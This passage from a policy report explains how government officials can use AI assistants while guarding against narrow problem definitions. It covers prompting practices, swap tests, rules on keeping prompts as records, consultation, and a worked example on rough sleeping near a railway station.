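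The delay or the tutoring may explain the drop in copied text better than stating a position does. In another group, the writing function unlocked on a timer, often before people had written an argument, and AI text made up 25 percent of their essays. The rule also didn't make the essays more varied across the group, at least on a measure of how much their meanings differed. All the participants had read the same four summaries, which may have limited the variety regardless of what the chatbot did.

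A prior statement also serves as a record, a use that doesn't depend on these results. In an invented scene in the AlgorithmWatch guidelines, a transport official lists the main stakeholders and trade-offs and sends the list to his manager before he consults a chatbot. The manager can later see what changed and ask why. Sending the statement to a colleague is better than pasting it into the first prompt, because an assistant may simply build on the official's view.

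### Asking for several definitions

An official can ask an AI assistant for four explanations of a rise in rough sleeping and, for each one, who could act, which options follow and which options it would lead her to overlook. The last question matters most, because she can look up a missing option once it has been named. The answer will be longer, and a weak explanation may get the same space as a strong one.

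An official could tell the assistant to ask about the local facts before it proposes any causes. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people had more diverse ideas when a model asked them questions than when it supplied ideas in one go. Their ideas after the questions were also more diverse than the ones they had started with. But nobody seems to have tested this request on a policy problem, and Shin and colleagues found no improvement when designers used a model to redefine problems, so the gain is uncertain.

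In *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), the American research institute RAND describes trying a more structured set of prompts on a strategy to reduce violent crime. The prompts first set out the objectives, the resource limits and several virtual stakeholders played by the model. The stakeholders criticise a draft and suggest changes. The model accepts the changes that better satisfy the requirements overall, writes a new draft and repeats the process. The idea comes from operations research, where programs search for a good solution through a series of small improvements.

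RAND reports that the resulting draft was much more detailed and closer to the evidence than the answer to a simple request. But it calls the work a "very small-scale pilot" and considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion.

Whoever writes the list of stakeholders strongly influences how the draft defines the problem. A police chief, a mayor and a shopkeeper would probably improve a plan for patrols, while a youth worker might question whether patrols are the right starting point. The model also simulates every stakeholder, so a virtual benefit claimant can raise only what the model associates with claimants. The method accepts changes for their overall effect, so it could reject one that matters greatly to a small group. An official who uses it should keep the rejected suggestions, since they may include an alternative definition of the problem.

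### Changing the wording, the reader and the model

Helming and Marsh recommend a "swap test," in which an official repeats a request with a different stated concern or audience and checks whether the recommendation changes. For a submitted argument, the official can remove or change the name of its source. Each version needs a new conversation. AlgorithmWatch's prompt tests show why such checks are useful, since a model reversed its verdict when the prompt named a different politician's office.

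Rewording a prompt can also produce more varied answers. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that, with the same model, a different prompt design could make essays more diverse in structure instead of more alike. The study didn't examine policy options, but it is evidence that a model's usual answer isn't fixed. Asking a second model may also add variety, though models from different companies often give the same default answer.

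If the answers differ, the official has found a choice that depended on the wording, but she still has to decide which answer is right. Agreement is harder to interpret. In the AlgorithmWatch scene, the transport officials build a shortlist from the options that recur across their prompts. Those options may be the best ones, or the model may just tend to suggest them. Their manager later objects that the chatbot played too large a part in creating the shortlist.

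Running several prompts also takes more time, money and energy than running one. Koopman reports that the UK guidance originally told civil servants to use lighter models and as few prompts as possible, before ministers revised it. Following that advice closely would have made it very difficult to run a swap test, which needs more than one prompt.

### Keeping the prompts with the file

A saved prompt lets a reviewer see what the official asked and what the assistant left out. It improves the official's own thinking at the time only if knowing that someone may read it makes her more careful. No study appears to have tested whether this happens. Archives and regulators already have rules on what to keep.

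In May 2026, Britain's information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued guidance called *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. The ICO confirmed that prompts and answers from using AI at work fall under freedom of information law if the authority holds them, and told authorities to move official material from the AI tool to their own records. Authorities can still refuse requests that are too burdensome. Searching is a real burden because government bodies received a record 94,526 information requests in 2025, according to Civil Service World's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*.

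American federal rules leave more room to discard material from the early stages. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) treats prompts as likely records if an agency saves them in its systems and staff share them or use them for official purposes. Agencies may destroy "intermediary" records after creating the document that follows from them. In one example, an employee asks an AI some preliminary questions for a white paper, then changes the focus of her assignment. If she never shares the answers or uses them in her research, they are probably not records.

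Officials often decide what the problem is at this stage. An AI answer can lead an official to drop a topic without contributing a word to the final paper, and she may not think of that as using AI. In Australia, the Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* requires agencies to manage records of prompts, responses and conversations, and to link AI-generated content to the final document. The National Archives of Australia is less strict and lets agencies decide what to keep according to risk.

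A complete log may be too long for anyone to read, so Helming and Marsh ask for a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the team accepted or doubted, and which other ways of framing the issue the team considered. But officials can't report an influence they didn't notice, so the log is useful as a backup when a reviewer doubts the short record.

Disclosure to the public can be shorter still. UK guidance from 2023, *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, told officials to cite the tool in a footnote, along with any sources they had used as inputs. Fourie and colleagues want fuller disclosure as AI's role moves from improving the language to contributing to the substance. Following their own advice, they disclose that a model helped them collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text and drafted the table of principles. The distinction between language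 and substance can mislead officials, though, because cutting a submission to one page looks like a change of language but can remove a problem definition.

### Asking people who would define it differently

All the practices so far depend on what one official and her assistant can think of. People who have slept rough, benefits staff or an expert from the opposing camp may know of a cause that neither would mention. In a study by Choi and colleagues, four policy experts found topics in interviews that GPT-4 had missed, though this is only indirect evidence.

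The order of a discussion affects which problem definitions come up. In the AlgorithmWatch scene, an official wants to take his shortlist to a meeting of experts and ask for criticism. His manager prefers to ask the experts for their own proposals first, so that the shortlist doesn't direct the conversation. Similarly, in a consultation, an open question about why rough sleeping has risen invites more definitions of the problem than a request for comments on a hostel plan.

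Consultation is probably the slowest practice, and departments can't use it for every brief. Someone also has to choose whom to invite, and well-organised groups are easier to reach than people without an address. A phone call to one outreach worker is much cheaper and may still reveal a cause that the brief left out.

### Comparing briefs across teams

No single official can see that forty colleagues have received the same explanation. Helming and Marsh therefore ask teams to meet periodically and compare a sample of AI-assisted documents with the records behind them. When several chatbot users reach the same view, they advise the team to treat this as "shared influence" rather than independent agreement. In their invented example, a review finds that chatbots usually put congestion charges first and mention disabled people only when asked.

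A meeting is easy to hold, but it depends on records of AI use. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates. Without central tracking, the ministry would struggle even to find a sample of documents to compare.

### One request about rough sleeping

Suppose a deputy mayor's office asks a council official for a one-page brief on moving rough sleepers away from the railway station before the Christmas market. If the official pastes the request into an AI assistant, it will probably suggest patrols, signs and perhaps some temporary beds. The request defines the problem as rough sleepers being near the station, so a plan succeeds if they are gone by December.

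The official could instead begin by writing her own note that private tenants are losing their homes and the hostel is full. She lists rent support, more hostel beds and outreach as possible responses, and sends the note to her manager before using the following prompts.

| Prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Rough sleeping in our city has risen since spring. Ask me up to five questions about the facts before you suggest causes." | Keeps the station, the market and the deputy mayor out of the diagnosis |
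| "Give four explanations that could fit. For each, list who could act, the options it suggests and the options it might hide." | Brings out several definitions |
| "What local evidence would count against each explanation?" | Gives her something to check |
| In new conversations and with a second model: the same request, first for local retailers, then for a tenants' charity | Shows what depends on the reader or the model |
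| "Argue against each option on this shortlist from the position of someone sleeping at the station." | Looks for objections before she consults real people |
| "Draft one page for the deputy mayor from these notes. Name the explanations we considered and left out." | Answers the original request without hiding the choice |

Before the last prompt, she phones the outreach team to ask what has changed since spring. Here is an invented example of the record she might give her manager.

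| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original request | Move rough sleepers from the station before the market |
| Her view beforehand | Lost tenancies and a full hostel; rent support, hostel beds, outreach |
| Added by the assistant | Treatment places and patrols |
| Effect of changing the reader | Patrols came first for retailers and last for the charity |
| Added by other people | Outreach team: 14 of 40 people were waiting for a first benefit payment |
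| Checked | Benefits agency confirmed 11 of the 14 cases |
| Recommended | Hostel beds now; a caseworker to speed up claims |
| Left out, with reasons | Patrols alone, which would move people elsewhere; rent support, which would take until spring |
| Full conversations | Saved with the brief |

The manager can see that the benefits problem came from the outreach team, not from any of the prompts. She can also see that the official considered rent support and rejected it for a reason. A finished brief wouldn't show whether an option was left out deliberately or by accident. The deputy mayor may still prefer patrols, but would choose them knowing about the other explanations.

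The whole sequence might take an afternoon, which would be too long for a routine reply. An official with a brief due in 20 minutes could still write the three-line note, ask for the four explanations and make the phone call.

### Human advisers frame problems too

These precautions make little sense unless officials define problems poorly without AI, and Gilbert (2026) argues in *How AI can transform policymaking* that they often do. She writes that more than once she watched "four blokes from the same school" make policy overnight in a room in Downing Street. She thinks such failures nearly always happen because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws.

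Gilbert's main example is the 2014 probation reform in England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice handed supervision of low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them partly by results. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. She says that anyone working in the field could have explained this, but the ministry went ahead without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff. Ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

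She also describes a 2022 order that prison staff stop calling prisoners "residents". She found no polling on whether the public cared, and suspects that the people who made the decision hadn't read the decades of research on how labels affect the treatment of offenders. An official who had asked an assistant for the evidence would probably have learned of this research within minutes.

Supporters of wider use also point to speed. Civil Service World's *Why the policy profession must embrace AI* quotes an official at Number 10 who says that an AI tool summarises 50 documents in seconds, a task that would normally take a day. The ten-minute results from Zhi and colleagues offer some experimental support, because people short of time used more or better arguments when they had a chatbot from the start. An assistant may well widen the search if the alternative is an informal discussion among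 a few friends.

The scale at which assistants are used is still a disadvantage. A widely used model may lead several departments to overlook the same thing at once, whereas the next small group in Downing Street will have different blind spots from the last.

An adviser's leanings are easier to recognise than an assistant's, but an exchange with an assistant can leave a complete transcript, which an informal conversation with an adviser does not. If the department kept that transcript, the origin of a policy would be easier to trace than it was before.

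Human advisers can answer for their advice, though Gilbert notes that those responsible have often moved on before a failure becomes clear. Because an AI assistant can't answer for its advice, CRAFT and the AlgorithmWatch guidelines both require a named person to take responsibility. That is fair only if the person has time to look for other definitions of the problem, so Helming and Marsh want departments to include the checks when they plan the work, even under pressure.
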